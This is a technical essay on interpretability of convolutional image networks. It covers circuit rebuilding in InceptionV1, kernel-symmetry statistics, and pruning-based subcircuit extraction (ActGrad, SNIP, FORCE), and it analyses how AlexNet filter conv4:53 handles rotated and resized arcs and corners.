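If people have read a circuit correctly, they should be able to rebuild it without copying the trained weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this for InceptionV1's curve detectors. They worked out an algorithm from the weights and used its main ideas to build a network from scratch. When they showed drawn curves to both networks, the hand-built detectors approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. Olah says the project reimplemented hundreds of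 units over five layers, using a small Python program to fill in the weights.

The match shows that the algorithm read from the weights is sufficient to produce similar responses to drawn curves. It does not establish that the trained network relies on that algorithm alone, because the hand-built and trained units could respond alike with different wiring, as the four-arc and ring detectors could. Each hand-built unit also prefers a single orientation, so the match supports the account of a circle detector's inputs but does not test how the detector combines them.

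### Statistics over whole layers

Hand-reading covers a few filters at a time. More recent studies measure patterns in all or many of a layer's kernels, which avoids relying on a few well-chosen examples. Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, average all the kernels in a layer into one mean kernel $K$ and measure how symmetric it is:

$$S(K) = 1 - \frac{1}{2\,|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \lVert T(\hat{K}) - \hat{K}\rVert_F$$

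The set $\mathcal{T}$ contains the seven rotations and reflections that map a square onto itself, not counting the one that leaves it unchanged. $\hat{K}$ is the mean kernel scaled to length 1, and the double bars denote the distance between two grids, the square root of the sum of their squared differences. A score of 1 means none of the seven transformations changes the kernel.

The study covers versions of AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and Inception, which are convolutional networks for recognising images. In VGG-16 and Inception-V3, the first layer's mean kernel was less symmetric than those of later layers, and symmetry tended to increase with depth, especially in VGG. In ResNet-18, symmetry dropped sharply at some layers, mainly those that move their kernels two positions at a time. The authors attribute these drops to uneven padding at the image edges. The symmetry was absent from VGG-16 before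 training and low in a version trained to count heads, so it depends on both training and the task.

It would be tempting to conclude that symmetric mean kernels make filters tolerant to rotation, but an average cannot show how any one filter is wired. Take the vertical-line kernel from the first section and average it with its horizontal counterpart:

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}-1&2&-1\\-1&2&-1\\-1&2&-1\end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1&-1\\2&2&2\\-1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-1&0.5&-1\\0.5&2&0.5\\-1&0.5&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

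Each line kernel scores about 0.6 for symmetry, and their average scores 1. A filter with one vertical and one horizontal kernel has the same mean as a filter with two copies of that average, although only the first has separate kernels for the two orientations. Averaging also discards which input channel each kernel is applied to. A perfectly symmetric kernel can still carry information about orientation if its input comes from an oriented filter. Alsallakh and colleagues point out that individual filters favour specific directions while the mean kernels do not.

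Comparing kernels in consecutive layers preserves more of this information. In *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*, Frija-Altarac and Toews (2025) approximate a three-by-three kernel by its average weight and its horizontal and vertical gradients. VGG16 and ResNet50 kept at least 92% of their original accuracy with kernels limited to these components. The gradients give each kernel a direction, which can be compared across layers.

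Frija-Altarac (2025) made this comparison in VGG16 in a master's thesis with the same title, written at the École de technologie supérieure in Montreal. Frija-Altarac assigned a dominant orientation to each filter and to the kernels that receive its output in the next layer, then counted the angles between them, giving more weight to kernels with stronger directional components. With random weights, all angles were about equally common. After training, the counts peaked at 0 and 180 degrees, so kernels tended to take their input from filters aligned with them. In simulations, two gradient kernels in sequence passed on the most signal when aligned and the least when at right angles.

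The cross-layer result is for VGG16 only, because ResNet's filters do not always connect directly to those in the next three-by-three layer. In both networks, the kernels within a filter tend to lie along one line, pointing in the same or opposite directions, and the strongest kernels become more symmetric with depth. The analysis covers the largest 10% of filters in each layer, and Frija-Altarac describes the results as preliminary.

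Alignment across layers is only weak support for the prediction that different orientations travel through different channels. A filter whose kernels point equally in all directions has no dominant orientation, so the method is least informative about the rotation-tolerant filters that matter here. Also, filters in the deepest layers mostly share a vertical orientation, and two layers of vertical filters would look aligned regardless of how they were connected.

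### Who chooses the connections

Examining individual circuits avoids the problems of averaging, but researchers have to choose which connections to examine. Hamblin and colleagues give the example of a car detector in InceptionV1, which earlier researchers had explained with three kernels, one each for windows, wheels and car bodies. That explanation leaves out every other connection into the detector. Hamblin and colleagues ask what justifies the choice and how much of the original response the three kernels preserve. Even if the choice is correct, the detectors in the previous layer, such as the one for wheels, still need explaining.

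*Zoom In* reports many smaller weights into the curve detectors whose role was not understood. If a circle detector has similar small connections and many of them contribute at every rotation, a diagram showing only the strongest connections would make the subcircuits look more separate than they are.

Hamblin and colleagues score every kernel by its estimated effect on the chosen filter, keep the highest-scoring ones, and measure how closely the reduced network reproduces the filter's original response. Keeping the largest weights could retain kernels that have little effect on the filter, because the signal from a large weight early in the network may later have to pass through a very small weight.

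## Extracting the subcircuit for one image by pruning

Hamblin and colleagues set up the extraction of a subcircuit as an optimisation problem. The experimenter picks a filter, one or more images and a maximum number of kernels, then looks for the set of kernels that changes the filter's response to those images the least:

$$\min_{\bar{\theta}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| f(\theta; x_i) - f(\bar{\theta}; x_i) \big| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\bar{\theta}\|_0 \le \kappa, \quad \bar{\theta}_j \in \{\theta_j, 0\}$$

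Here $\theta$ stands for the kernels of the full network, $\bar{\theta}$ for those of the reduced network, $f$ for the filter's response and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the images. $\|\bar{\theta}\|_0$ is the number of nonzero kernels, and $\kappa$ is its upper limit. The last condition rules out retraining.

Most pruning is instead meant to make a network smaller or faster, and it usually involves retraining. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) removed one filter at a time and retrained the network briefly after each removal. Engineers prefer to remove whole filters because ordinary hardware gains little speed when the removed weights are scattered. Hamblin and colleagues remove kernels because each kernel is one connection in a circuit diagram.

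There are more than $10^{43}$ ways to choose 13 kernels from the 12,864 that lead to one filter in AlexNet's third layer, which is too many to try. Hamblin and colleagues therefore rank the kernels by their estimated effects, called saliency scores, and keep the top $\kappa$.

### Scoring a kernel

An experimenter could measure a kernel's effect directly by setting it to zero and running the network again, but this takes one run per kernel for every image. Derivatives give an estimate for all the kernels from one forward pass and one backward pass.

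The score that Hamblin and colleagues rely on most is ActGrad, which multiplies an activation by a gradient. Suppose a kernel contributes the value $a$ at one position in its map, and treat $f$ as a function of $a$ with everything else fixed. The derivative is the slope of $f$ at the current value. Following a straight line with that slope back to $a = 0$ gives a first-order Taylor approximation:

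$$f(0) \approx f(a) - a\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |f(a) - f(0)| \approx \left| a\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} \right|$$

A kernel contributes a value at every position of its map, which has height $H$ and width $W$, so the score is an average over positions:

$$S_{\text{ActGrad}} = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{w=1}^{W} \left| a_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}} \right|$$

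Molchanov and colleagues introduced this kind of score for whole filters, using the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, as $f$. Hamblin and colleagues replaced the loss with the response of one filter. They also take the absolute value before averaging over positions, whereas Molchanov and colleagues average first, which lets positive and negative effects cancel. If a kernel raises the response by 3 through one position and lowers it by 3 through another, averaging first gives a score of 0. The formula above gives the kernel a high score, although removing it alone would hardly change the response.

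The approximation leaves out a remainder that depends on how $f$ curves. Molchanov and colleagues dropped it mainly because calculating it takes a lot of computation, and partly because ReLUs tend to keep it small. A network of convolutions and ReLUs is piecewise linear, so the estimate is accurate as long as removing the value does not switch any ReLU on or off.

When a ReLU does switch, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose an earlier filter receives 2 from one kernel and −3 from another. The total is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. A small change to either value leaves the output at 0, so the derivative is zero and both kernels get a score of zero. But removing the second kernel would raise the output to 2. ActGrad can therefore overlook a kernel that completely suppresses an earlier filter, as might happen when a curve detector inhibits another with the opposite orientation.

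SNIP starts from the weights instead of the activations. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, multiply each weight by a switch $c$ that is 1 when the connection is on and 0 when it is off. The derivative of the response with respect to the switch, taken while the switch is on, is $w\,\partial f/\partial w$. For a kernel with $K_h \times K_w$ weights, Hamblin and colleagues use

$$S_{\text{SNIP}} = \frac{1}{K_h K_w} \sum_{h=1}^{K_h}\sum_{w=1}^{K_w} \left| \mathbf{w}_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \mathbf{w}_{h,w}} \right|$$

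Lee and colleagues designed the score for untrained networks, but the formula works equally well for a trained one. It is also closely related to ActGrad. Without the absolute values, summing the SNIP terms over a kernel's weights gives the same total as summing the ActGrad terms over its map. The two scores differ only in which terms they take the absolute value of before summing, and in whether they divide by the number of weights or the number of positions.

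As a baseline, Hamblin and colleagues score kernels by the average size of their weights:

$$S_{\text{mag}} = \frac{1}{K_h K_w} \sum_{h=1}^{K_h}\sum_{w=1}^{K_w} |\mathbf{w}_{h,w}|$$

Kernels with no path to the chosen filter score zero. This score is the same for every image, so pruning by it cannot produce different subcircuits for two rotations of an arc.

### An example with three kernels

For example, a filter might output the sum of three kernel values at a single position, with no bias. For image 1 the values are 4, 0 and −1, so the filter outputs 3. For image 2 they are 0, 5 and −1, so it outputs 4. Because the output is a sum, its derivative with respect to each kernel value is 1, and each kernel's ActGrad score is the absolute value of its contribution. The scores are 4, 0 and 1 for image 1, and 0, 5 and 1 for image 2. Keeping the two highest-scoring kernels leaves kernels 1 and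 3 for image 1, and kernels 2 and 3 for image 2.

| Kernels kept | Response to image 1 | Response to image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 (subcircuit for image 1) | 3 | −1 |
| 2 and 3 (subcircuit for image 2) | −1 | 4 |
| 1 only | 4 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 5 |

The subcircuit for image 1 reproduces the full response to that image but gives −1 instead of 4 for image 2. The subcircuit for image 2 fails on image 1 in the same way. A filter with separate excitatory connections for two images and one inhibitory kernel that affects both should produce this pattern.

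Keeping only kernel 1 removes the inhibition, which raises the response to image 1 from 3 to 4. A subcircuit that responds more strongly than the full filter is not an improvement, because the objective penalizes an overshoot of 1 as much as an undershoot of 1.

Kernel 3 survives because the scores use absolute values. A signed score would rank it below kernel 2 for image 1, although kernel 2 contributes nothing to that image. Molchanov and colleagues have evidence that absolute values are the better choice, at least for accuracy. They retrained VGG-16 to identify bird species and measured how removing each filter changed the loss. When they then removed filters in sequence without further retraining, starting with those that had changed the loss least in either direction preserved more accuracy than starting with those whose removal had lowered it most. Removing some filters individually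 did lower the loss, but the large changes accumulated and made the network unstable.

The choice of kernels also depends on whether the experimenter wants a subcircuit for one image or a circuit for the whole filter. For several images, Hamblin and colleagues add up each kernel's scores across the images. In the example, the totals are 4, 5 and 2, so the best pair for both images is kernels 1 and 2. Pruning therefore removes the inhibitory kernel 3, even though it belongs to both subcircuits, and both responses are too high by 1.

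### Removing many kernels at once

ActGrad and SNIP estimate the effect of removing one kernel from the full network, but the experiment removes thousands together. Suppose a first-layer kernel affects the filter only through one second-layer kernel. Once that second-layer kernel is removed, the first-layer kernel has no effect, but it may still be kept in the circuit because its score was computed on the full network.

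FORCE, short for "foresight connection sensitivity", addresses this by scoring the kernels again as the network shrinks. de Jorge, Sanyal and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Skeletonization*, remove some of the weights, recompute the SNIP scores in the reduced network, and repeat until they reach the target. The number left after round $t$ of $T$ is

$$k_t = \exp\{\alpha \log k + (1-\alpha)\log m\}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{t}{T}$$

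where $m$ is the number at the start and $k$ the number at the end. Every round keeps the same fraction of what remained. Hamblin and colleagues use ten rounds, so going from 12,864 kernels to 13 would mean roughly halving the number each time, to about 6,450, then 3,240, and so on. A kernel that drops out early can return. FORCE sets it to zero but goes on computing its derivative, and the new score multiplies that derivative by the original weight.

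de Jorge and colleagues showed how much rescoring can matter when very little of a network is left. They pruned untrained networks to 0.5% of their weights and then trained them to sort small photographs into ten classes. With a single round of SNIP, accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing. With several rounds it rose to as much as 90%. In a related method called Iterative SNIP, where removed weights cannot return, it reached 89%.

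Those results concern how well a pruned network learns, whereas an extracted subcircuit needs to reproduce the original response. Hamblin and colleagues point out that high connection sensitivity and a faithful response are different goals. They also warn that the final circuit could drift from the original response, because each round of FORCE estimates the change from the previous reduced network. Ten rounds may also be too few. De Jorge and colleagues used 60 or 300 in their main experiments and found that FORCE sometimes needs more rounds than Iterative SNIP to settle on a good set of weights.

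### From a whole map to one activation

A filter produces a map of values, so the experimenter has to decide which number $f$ stands for. Hamblin and colleagues use one number for a whole circuit and another for a subcircuit:

$$f_{\text{circuit}}(x) = \sum_{h,w} |A_{h,w}|, \qquad f_{\text{subcircuit}}(x) = \max_{h,w} A_{h,w}$$

where $A$ is the filter's activation map for image $x$. The sum covers the filter's response to everything in the picture, including the background, and gives negative values the same weight as positive ones. The maximum is the filter's top activation. Its gradient reaches only the part of the image inside that position's receptive field, so activity elsewhere in the image adds nothing to a kernel's score. In a photograph of several circles, the sum would favour kernels that respond to any of them, while the top activation would pick out the kernels behind the strongest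 single response.

The measure of success also changes. For whole circuits, Hamblin and colleagues use the correlation between the original and reduced responses across many images. Correlation ignores a constant shift or a change of scale, so kernels 1 and 2 in the example would get a perfect score even though the responses to both images are too high by the same amount. This is acceptable for a whole circuit because a simple correction recovers the original responses.

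Correlation is of little use for a few similar images and meaningless for a single image. For subcircuits, the error is instead the absolute difference between the original and reduced activations, divided by the mean of the original activations. By this measure, kernels 1 and 2 have an error of 1/3.5, or about 29%.

### How well whole filters survive pruning

Before dissecting any filter, Hamblin and colleagues tested the scores on whole circuits in AlexNet, VGG11, ResNet18, an Inception network and a version of AlexNet that they had trained to use fewer kernels. In each network they chose 60 filters at random, spread evenly from the third convolutional layer to the last. They started at the third layer so that the circuits would span several layers. They scored the kernels on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two from each class, and extracted circuits at 13 densities between 99% and 0.1%.

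Density here means the share of relevant kernels that the circuit keeps. A kernel is relevant if it has a path to the chosen filter. Papers on pruning usually report "sparsity" instead, but Lee and colleagues use that word for the share of weights removed, while Hamblin and colleagues use it for the share kept.

ActGrad, SNIP and FORCE performed about equally well, though ActGrad did slightly better at some densities. All three preserved the responses better than pruning by weight magnitude did. Hamblin and colleagues take this as support for their view that a single filter depends on fewer of the kernels in a layer than the network's final output does.

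Weight magnitude can do better than gradient-based scores when the goal is to preserve the network's final output. Molchanov and colleagues compared several scores with how removing each filter actually changed AlexNet's loss on ImageNet. Ranking the filters by weight magnitude gave a correlation of 0.67 with the true ranking. Their gradient-based Taylor score gave 0.11, rising to 0.55 after they rescaled it within each layer. The advantage of gradient-based scores in the circuit experiments may therefore be specific to preserving one filter.

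The comparison has two weaknesses as a guide to subcircuits. Hamblin and colleagues measured the correlations on the same 2,000 photographs they used to score the kernels, so the results could be somewhat worse on new images. They also compared the scores only on whole circuits and then chose ActGrad for all the later experiments, including those on single images. A different score could be best for a single arc.

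They used ActGrad to extract circuits for all 896 filters in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers, in both the original network and the version with fewer kernels. In the version with fewer kernels, every filter's circuit had a correlation above 0.99 at a density of 50%. At densities of 20% and below, the filters differed more and more from one another. Some lost their original pattern of responses quickly, while others kept it even at 0.1%.

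The circuit of 13 kernels is one of the extreme cases. Its strongest connections appear to detect a magenta dot to the right of the centre of the receptive field. The synthetic image that most excites the full filter looks far more complicated, so the main computation would have been hard to guess from that image alone.

### Training AlexNet to use fewer kernels

Hamblin and colleagues made the second version of AlexNet because they wanted the smallest possible circuits, and reasoned that it would help to start from a network that already used few kernels. They trained an existing AlexNet for another 50 passes through the data with a penalty on its weights, using a method from *Hierarchical Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). For each convolutional layer, the main part of the penalty is

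$$R_{1/2} = \sum_{j} \Big( \sum_{i} \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{h,w} |w_{i,j,h,w}|} \Big)^2$$

where $j$ runs over the input channels and $i$ over the output channels. The expression under the square root is the total size of one kernel's weights. A square root is steepest near zero, so the penalty presses hardest on kernels that are already small, and tends to empty them completely instead of shrinking all kernels a little. A second, simpler penalty adds up the absolute values of all the weights.

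The resulting network's first choice of label was correct for 53.03% of ImageNet test images, compared with 56.55% for the original. All the kernels in its first layer remained in use. In the next four layers, 82%, 54%, 63% and 58% of the kernels were still above a small threshold.

These figures make the result for 50% density less surprising. The penalty had already pushed between 18% and 46% of the kernels in the later layers almost to zero, so many of the kernels removed by pruning did almost nothing. Circuits from this network come directly from its own trained weights, but they may not exist in the original AlexNet because the extra training changed the weights.

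### Normalising scores and tidying the circuit

Scores in one layer can be systematically higher than in another, either because its kernels matter more or because gradients grow or shrink on their way back through the network. One remedy is min-max normalisation, which rescales the scores within each layer so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$S'_j = \frac{S_j - \min_{i} S_i}{\max_{i} S_i - \min_{i} S_i}$$

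Molchanov and colleagues found that rescaling their scores made the resulting ranking of filters much more accurate. In the network for bird species, its correlation with the true ranking was 0.14 with raw scores, 0.67 with min-max normalisation and 0.73 when they divided each score by the overall size of the scores in its layer.

Hamblin and colleagues found no such clear benefit, as min-max normalisation improved the match to the original responses for some filters and worsened it for others. It also changed the shape of the circuits. When they extracted circuits at 10% density for 20 filters in the regularised AlexNet, the version trained with the penalties, the circuits contained almost all of the first-layer kernels without normalisation but only 35% to 60% with it. This choice affects any later comparison of two subcircuits, because if both keep nearly the whole first layer, they will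 overlap heavily there regardless of how the filter handles rotation.

A filter that loses all its kernels still has its bias, so it keeps sending a constant signal to the next layer. Hamblin and colleagues remove such filters entirely, bias included, when they draw circuit diagrams. In the regularised AlexNet, this made a difference only at densities below 10%, and usually a small one. In some cases, removing the biases brought the circuit closer to the original filter.

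A pruned circuit may also contain dead ends, which are kernels with no remaining path forward to the chosen filter or back to the image. Deleting them makes the circuit smaller without changing what it computes, as long as no leftover bias still sends a signal through them. An experimenter should delete them before counting shared kernels, because otherwise two subcircuits could seem to overlap in parts that do nothing.

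At very low densities, pruning may leave no path from the image to the filter. Among the ActGrad circuits from the regularised AlexNet, this happened to 5.7% at a density of 1%, 29.8% at 0.5% and 80.7% at 0.1%. Hamblin and colleagues counted disconnected circuits as having a correlation of zero, so these circuits account for part of the drop in performance at the lowest densities. The 13-kernel circuit has a density of about 0.1%, at which most ActGrad circuits from the regularised network were disconnected.

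These breaks can occur because choosing kernels by their individual scores does not guarantee one in every layer, which a working path needs. If a subcircuit for one arc does not respond to another, the experimenter should check that the subcircuit is still connected and still reproduces the response to its own arc.

### Circuits made of filters instead of kernels

Two later methods extract circuits from vision networks by choosing filters, which their authors call neurons. *Cross-Layer Attribution*, the method of Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, scores pairs of filters in successive layers. For filter $m$ in one layer and filter $n$ in the next, the score is

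$$S_{m,n} = |a_m|\,\frac{\partial \|A_n\|_2}{\partial a_m}$$

where $a_m$ is the activation of the first filter and $\|A_n\|_2$ is the overall size of the second filter's map. Like ActGrad, it multiplies an activation by a gradient, but the gradient covers only the step to the next layer, not the whole path to one chosen filter.

Rajaram and colleagues average the scores over a set of images and keep a fixed number of filters, $k$, in each layer. They start with the filters that have the highest total scores. They then go back and forth through the layers, replacing each layer's selection with the $k$ filters most strongly linked to the current selection in the neighbouring layers, and stop when the selection no longer changes.

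With 100 photographs of cars and five filters per layer, the method recovered all four filters in the car circuit that researchers had traced by hand in InceptionV1, along with other filters that respond to cars. Rajaram and colleagues also trained InceptionV1 on composite pictures, each containing objects from two categories, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas. Cutting the connections in the circuit for one object reduced accuracy on pictures containing that object much more than cutting the connections of the most active filters did. Cutting the connections of filters chosen by weight size had almost no effect.

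*Granular Concept Circuits*, a 2025 paper by Kwon, Lee and Choi at the computer-vision conference ICCV, extracts several circuits for a single image. The method starts from filters whose response to the image ranks in the top 1% of their responses to all images, and works forwards through the network. It scores each connection in two ways. The first score is how much the later filter's activation drops when the earlier filter is set to zero, with any increase counted as zero. The second is the share of the images that most strongly activate the earlier filter that also strongly activate the later one. The method keeps every connection that exceeds a threshold on both scores, and continues from the newly reached filters until it finds no more.

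The number of filters can therefore vary from layer to layer. Cross-Layer Attribution requires the same number in every layer, which Rajaram and colleagues name as their method's main limitation. For a photograph of a scoreboard, Kwon and colleagues found 17 circuits, including one each for the sky, flags and a clock.

To test whether the circuits matter, Kwon and colleagues set all the filters in them to zero and measured the drop in the network's score for the image's class. Over 100 images and four convolutional networks, the average drop was 8.60, compared with 2.35 for the same number of randomly chosen filters and 1.74 for filters outside the circuits. In a separate test on the last block of ResNet-50, removing connections in order of importance reduced performance slightly faster with Cross-Layer Attribution than with Kwon and colleagues' method. They argue that their method gives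 a finer breakdown in return, but acknowledge that it may spread one concept over several circuits.

Neither method is well suited to studying rotation. Both select whole filters, so their circuits would not show whether two arcs use different kernels in the same filter. Both also favour excitatory connections. Cross-Layer Attribution gives an inhibitory connection a negative score, and the first test of Kwon and colleagues gives it a score of zero. In the three-kernel example, both would lose the inhibition that keeps the response to image 1 at 3.

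The requirement for shared images is also a problem for shapes built from parts. The photographs that most excite a detector for the top of a circle may not be those that most excite the circle detector, so the second test could reject the connection between them. Kernel pruning does not require shared images. It starts from the response of a single filter and produces a reduced network that the experimenter can run on any other arc.

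## Testing a subcircuit on other rotations and sizes

After pruning the network for one arc, an experimenter can run the subcircuit on other arcs to test whether the same kernels are enough for them. Hamblin and colleagues ran this test across a whole response surface, first with arcs and then with right-angled corners.

### Two arcs and one circle detector

The filter they chose, conv4:53, is number 53 in AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer. They identified it as a detector of concentric circles by looking at the photographs that excite it most and a synthetic image generated to excite it. The photographs also made them suspect it responds to circles of any size. They wanted to know whether it combines simpler detectors for curves or lines, and whether it needs different curves for circles of different sizes.

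Each test image showed a 90-degree arc of a circle. Hamblin and colleagues varied the circle's radius and the angle from its centre to the midpoint of the arc. They fitted the images to the receptive field of the central position in the filter's activation map and recorded the activation only at that position. If they had taken the highest value anywhere in the map, a shifted arc could have produced the same reading from a different position, and the surface would have shown less about where the edges need to be.

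The filter's activation was positive over most of the surface, so the filter tolerates changes in both rotation and size. The activation also rose and fell in a regular pattern along both axes. Hamblin and colleagues report this pattern without explaining it. A filter that adds up a limited number of oriented detectors should produce the ripple along the rotation axis, because an arc that falls between two of them activates neither fully. The ripple along the size axis could come from the concentric rings, if an arc excites the filter more when its radius matches a ring than when it falls between rings. Neither explanation has been tested.

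Hamblin and colleagues then picked a high peak on the surface, pruned the network for that one arc using ActGrad scores, and measured the whole surface again. The subcircuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same rotation, but no longer responded to arcs at other rotations. They repeated the procedure for a peak at a different rotation. The second subcircuit also kept its response across sizes, and it did not respond at the first subcircuit's rotations. The intersection over union (IoU) of the two subcircuits was below 0.1, so fewer than one in ten of the kernels found in either subcircuit were in both.

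They conclude that conv4:53 has separable subcircuits for arcs at different rotations and a shared subcircuit for arcs of different sizes at the same rotation. This matches the prediction based on the weights of InceptionV1's circle detectors.

The response across sizes also rules out a simpler explanation for the loss, which is that pruning damaged the subcircuit. Heavy pruning can disconnect a subcircuit or weaken it so much that it responds only to the image used to extract it. A subcircuit damaged in that way would have failed on new sizes as well as new rotations, but this one failed only when the arc was rotated.

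Hamblin and colleagues do not report the density of the arc subcircuits, meaning the fraction of kernels they keep. For the arcs, they followed a procedure they had used on a filter that responds to both terrier faces and metal cylinders. In that earlier test, they extracted subcircuits at 70 densities between 50% and 0.5%, and compared the pair at the lowest density where each still reproduced its own activations to within 15%. Density matters because a subcircuit that keeps half of the kernels may respond to several rotations, while one that keeps 0.5% may respond to only one. A curve showing how the response to each rotation fades as density falls would be more informative than a single surface.

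The overlap figure is also hard to interpret layer by layer. Hamblin and colleagues say it holds "across all layers", which could mean that the IoU was below 0.1 in every layer or only when they counted the kernels of all layers together. The first layer contains only a few hundred of the kernels that lead to a filter in the fourth layer, whereas the second and third contain tens of thousands. In a combined count, two subcircuits could share the entire first layer and still have a very low IoU. This is plausible because Hamblin and colleagues' ActGrad circuits for whole filters in the regularised AlexNet kept almost all of the first-layer kernels at a density of 10%.

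### Right-angled corners

A filter that adds up pieces of curve might also respond to squares. Two straight lines that touch an arc at its ends and meet outside it can form a right-angled corner, and near those ends the corner and the arc have edges in the same place and direction. Hamblin and colleagues reasoned that a corner might therefore partly activate the arc detectors. They suspected that the filter has other subcircuits that inhibit its response to corners, which would make it respond to circles but not to squares.

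They made a second set of images with a corner in place of each arc, varied in rotation and size in the same way. The filter's activation was negative for corners at every rotation and size. It rose and fell with rotation but hardly changed with size. They then pruned subcircuits for two selected corners. Each subcircuit still inhibited the filter when the corner's size changed. Different corner angles had separable subcircuits, with an IoU again below 0.1.

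A negative activation does not by itself show inhibition, because a filter with a negative bias also gives a negative value for a blank image. The pruning results make bias a less likely explanation. A constant bias would lower the response to every corner by the same amount, so it could not explain why each subcircuit lost its inhibition at some angles and kept it at others. Reporting the activation for a blank image would still have been useful, because readers could then see how far below that value the corners lowered the filter's activation.

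The ReLU passes zero to the next layer whether a corner gives −1 or −10, so inhibition from a corner can change the filter's output only when something else in the receptive field excites the filter at the same time. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, argue more generally that the ReLU gives inhibition a different role from excitation. In their account, negative weights, about half of the weights in a typical deep network, narrow what excites a filter. They support this with experiments in which they removed inhibitory connections. A follow-up test for conv4:53 would be to draw a corner and an arc together, then remove the kernels in the corner's subcircuit and check whether the response rises.

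### Why the same kernels work at different sizes

The arc results make geometric sense. Put the centre of the circle at the origin, and let $r$ be its radius and $\varphi$ the angle to the midpoint of the arc. The points on the arc are

$$p(t) = r\,(\cos t, \sin t), \qquad \varphi - 45^\circ \le t \le \varphi + 45^\circ$$

and the direction of the outline at each point is

$$\frac{p'(t)}{\lVert p'(t)\rVert} = (-\sin t, \cos t)$$

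The second expression does not contain the radius, so a large arc and a small one at the same rotation have edges running in the same directions, from $\varphi + 45^\circ$ to $\varphi + 135^\circ$. Enlarging the arc makes it longer and less sharply curved, and moves each piece of edge outwards.

Convolution handles the movement in the early layers. But the experimenters measured the filter's response at a single position, so the later kernels also need suitable weights at the new location. Hamblin and colleagues kept or removed whole kernels, so a kernel that survived pruning for a small arc still had those weights. Their software can also prune individual weights, and repeating the test that way might well reveal different weights for different sizes.

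Some filters tolerate movement of a shape even when the experimenter reads their response at only one position. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* found many individual units that kept preferring the same boundary curvature when the shape moved. With such units, a circle detector could more easily use the same kernels at several sizes.

The change in bend has little effect at first but becomes important within a layer or two. Across the 11-pixel width of a first-layer kernel, an arc with a radius of 50 pixels departs from a straight line by only about 0.3 pixels. Across the 51-pixel receptive field of a second-layer filter, it departs by about 7 pixels, and tighter arcs depart by more. From the second layer onwards, AlexNet could have had separate groups of curve detectors for tight and wide arcs. The geometry makes shared kernels likely near the input, but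 only the experiment shows that the sharing continues up to conv4:53.

In an appendix, Hamblin and colleagues give an explanation that relies on the same property of convolution, but it covers only corners, not arcs.

### Why rotation changes the kernels

Turning the arc changes $\varphi$ and with it the directions of the edges. A line looks the same after half a turn, so there are 180 degrees of possible line orientations, and a 90-degree arc covers half of them. If two arcs differ in rotation by $d$ degrees, where $d$ is between 0 and 180, the range of line orientations they have in common is

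$$|90^\circ - d|$$

Arcs a quarter turn apart share no orientations except at their ends, while arcs half a turn apart, such as the top and bottom of a circle, share all of them. The top and bottom bend in opposite directions, though, and a curve detector can tell them apart.

Suppose an idealised filter has one kernel for each of eight line detectors, and each detector responds to a different 22.5-degree slice of the 180 degrees. Any arc whose ends fall on the boundaries between slices activates four detectors. Suppose another filter has one kernel for each of sixteen curve detectors, which divide the full 360 degrees into slices of the same size. Such an arc also activates four of these. If a subcircuit contains only the kernels that carry a signal, the overlap (IoU) of two subcircuits depends on the difference in rotation as follows.

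| Difference in rotation | Line orientations in common | IoU with line detectors | IoU with curve detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 90° | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 45° | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 90° | 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 135° | 45° | 0.33 | 0 |
| 180° | 90° | 1 | 0 |

The two kinds of wiring give the same overlap up to a quarter turn and differ most at half a turn. If conv4:53 mainly combines straight line segments, a subcircuit extracted for the top arc should also respond to the bottom arc, and its surface should show a second band 180 degrees from the first. If it combines curve detectors, the second band should be weak or missing. Both could be true at different depths, since *Curve Circuits* found that curve detectors in InceptionV1 are built from line and edge detectors.

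Hamblin and colleagues write that the first subcircuit lost its sensitivity to arcs at rotations different from its target. They do not discuss opposite arcs. Taken literally, their description includes the opposite arc, which favours curve detectors, but a description this general could easily omit a faint second band, like the echoes in InceptionV1's early curve detectors.

The prediction also depends on how the arcs were drawn. A thin bright line has a dark-to-bright edge on one side and a bright-to-dark edge on the other, so turning it by 180 degrees produces the same pair of edges. The boundary of a filled disc is a single edge, and the same turn reverses its contrast. Detectors sensitive to the direction of contrast would respond differently to the top and bottom of the disc even if they were not sensitive to curvature.

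### Corners that repeat every quarter turn

A subcircuit extracted for one corner also inhibits the filter when the corner is rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Hamblin and colleagues attribute this to the corner's two lines, which have the same pair of orientations after each quarter turn. A 45-degree turn changes both orientations.

Hamblin and colleagues also generated images that drive each corner subcircuit to its most negative response. The images contained many shifted copies of perpendicular lines, as the explanation predicts.

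The paper seems inconsistent about how often the pattern repeats. The main text says that different corner angles have separable subcircuits "mod 45°", while the appendix says that a subcircuit keeps its inhibition for all corners "mod 90°". Treating angles mod 90° means ignoring differences that are multiples of 90 degrees. By the same reading, mod 45° would make corners 45 degrees apart equivalent, although their edges have the least in common. The two statements are consistent if the corners chosen for pruning were 45 degrees apart and each subcircuit also covered quarter turns of its corner. This is an inference, but it fits the geometry and the appendix's explanation.

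The explanation also weakens the idea that these subcircuits exist to reject squares. A subcircuit that responds to shifted copies of two lines does not require the lines to meet, so it may be inhibiting long straight edges in general. If so, a single line or a cross would also produce a negative response. Testing single lines would show whether the filter's response to a corner differs from the sum of its responses to the two edges.

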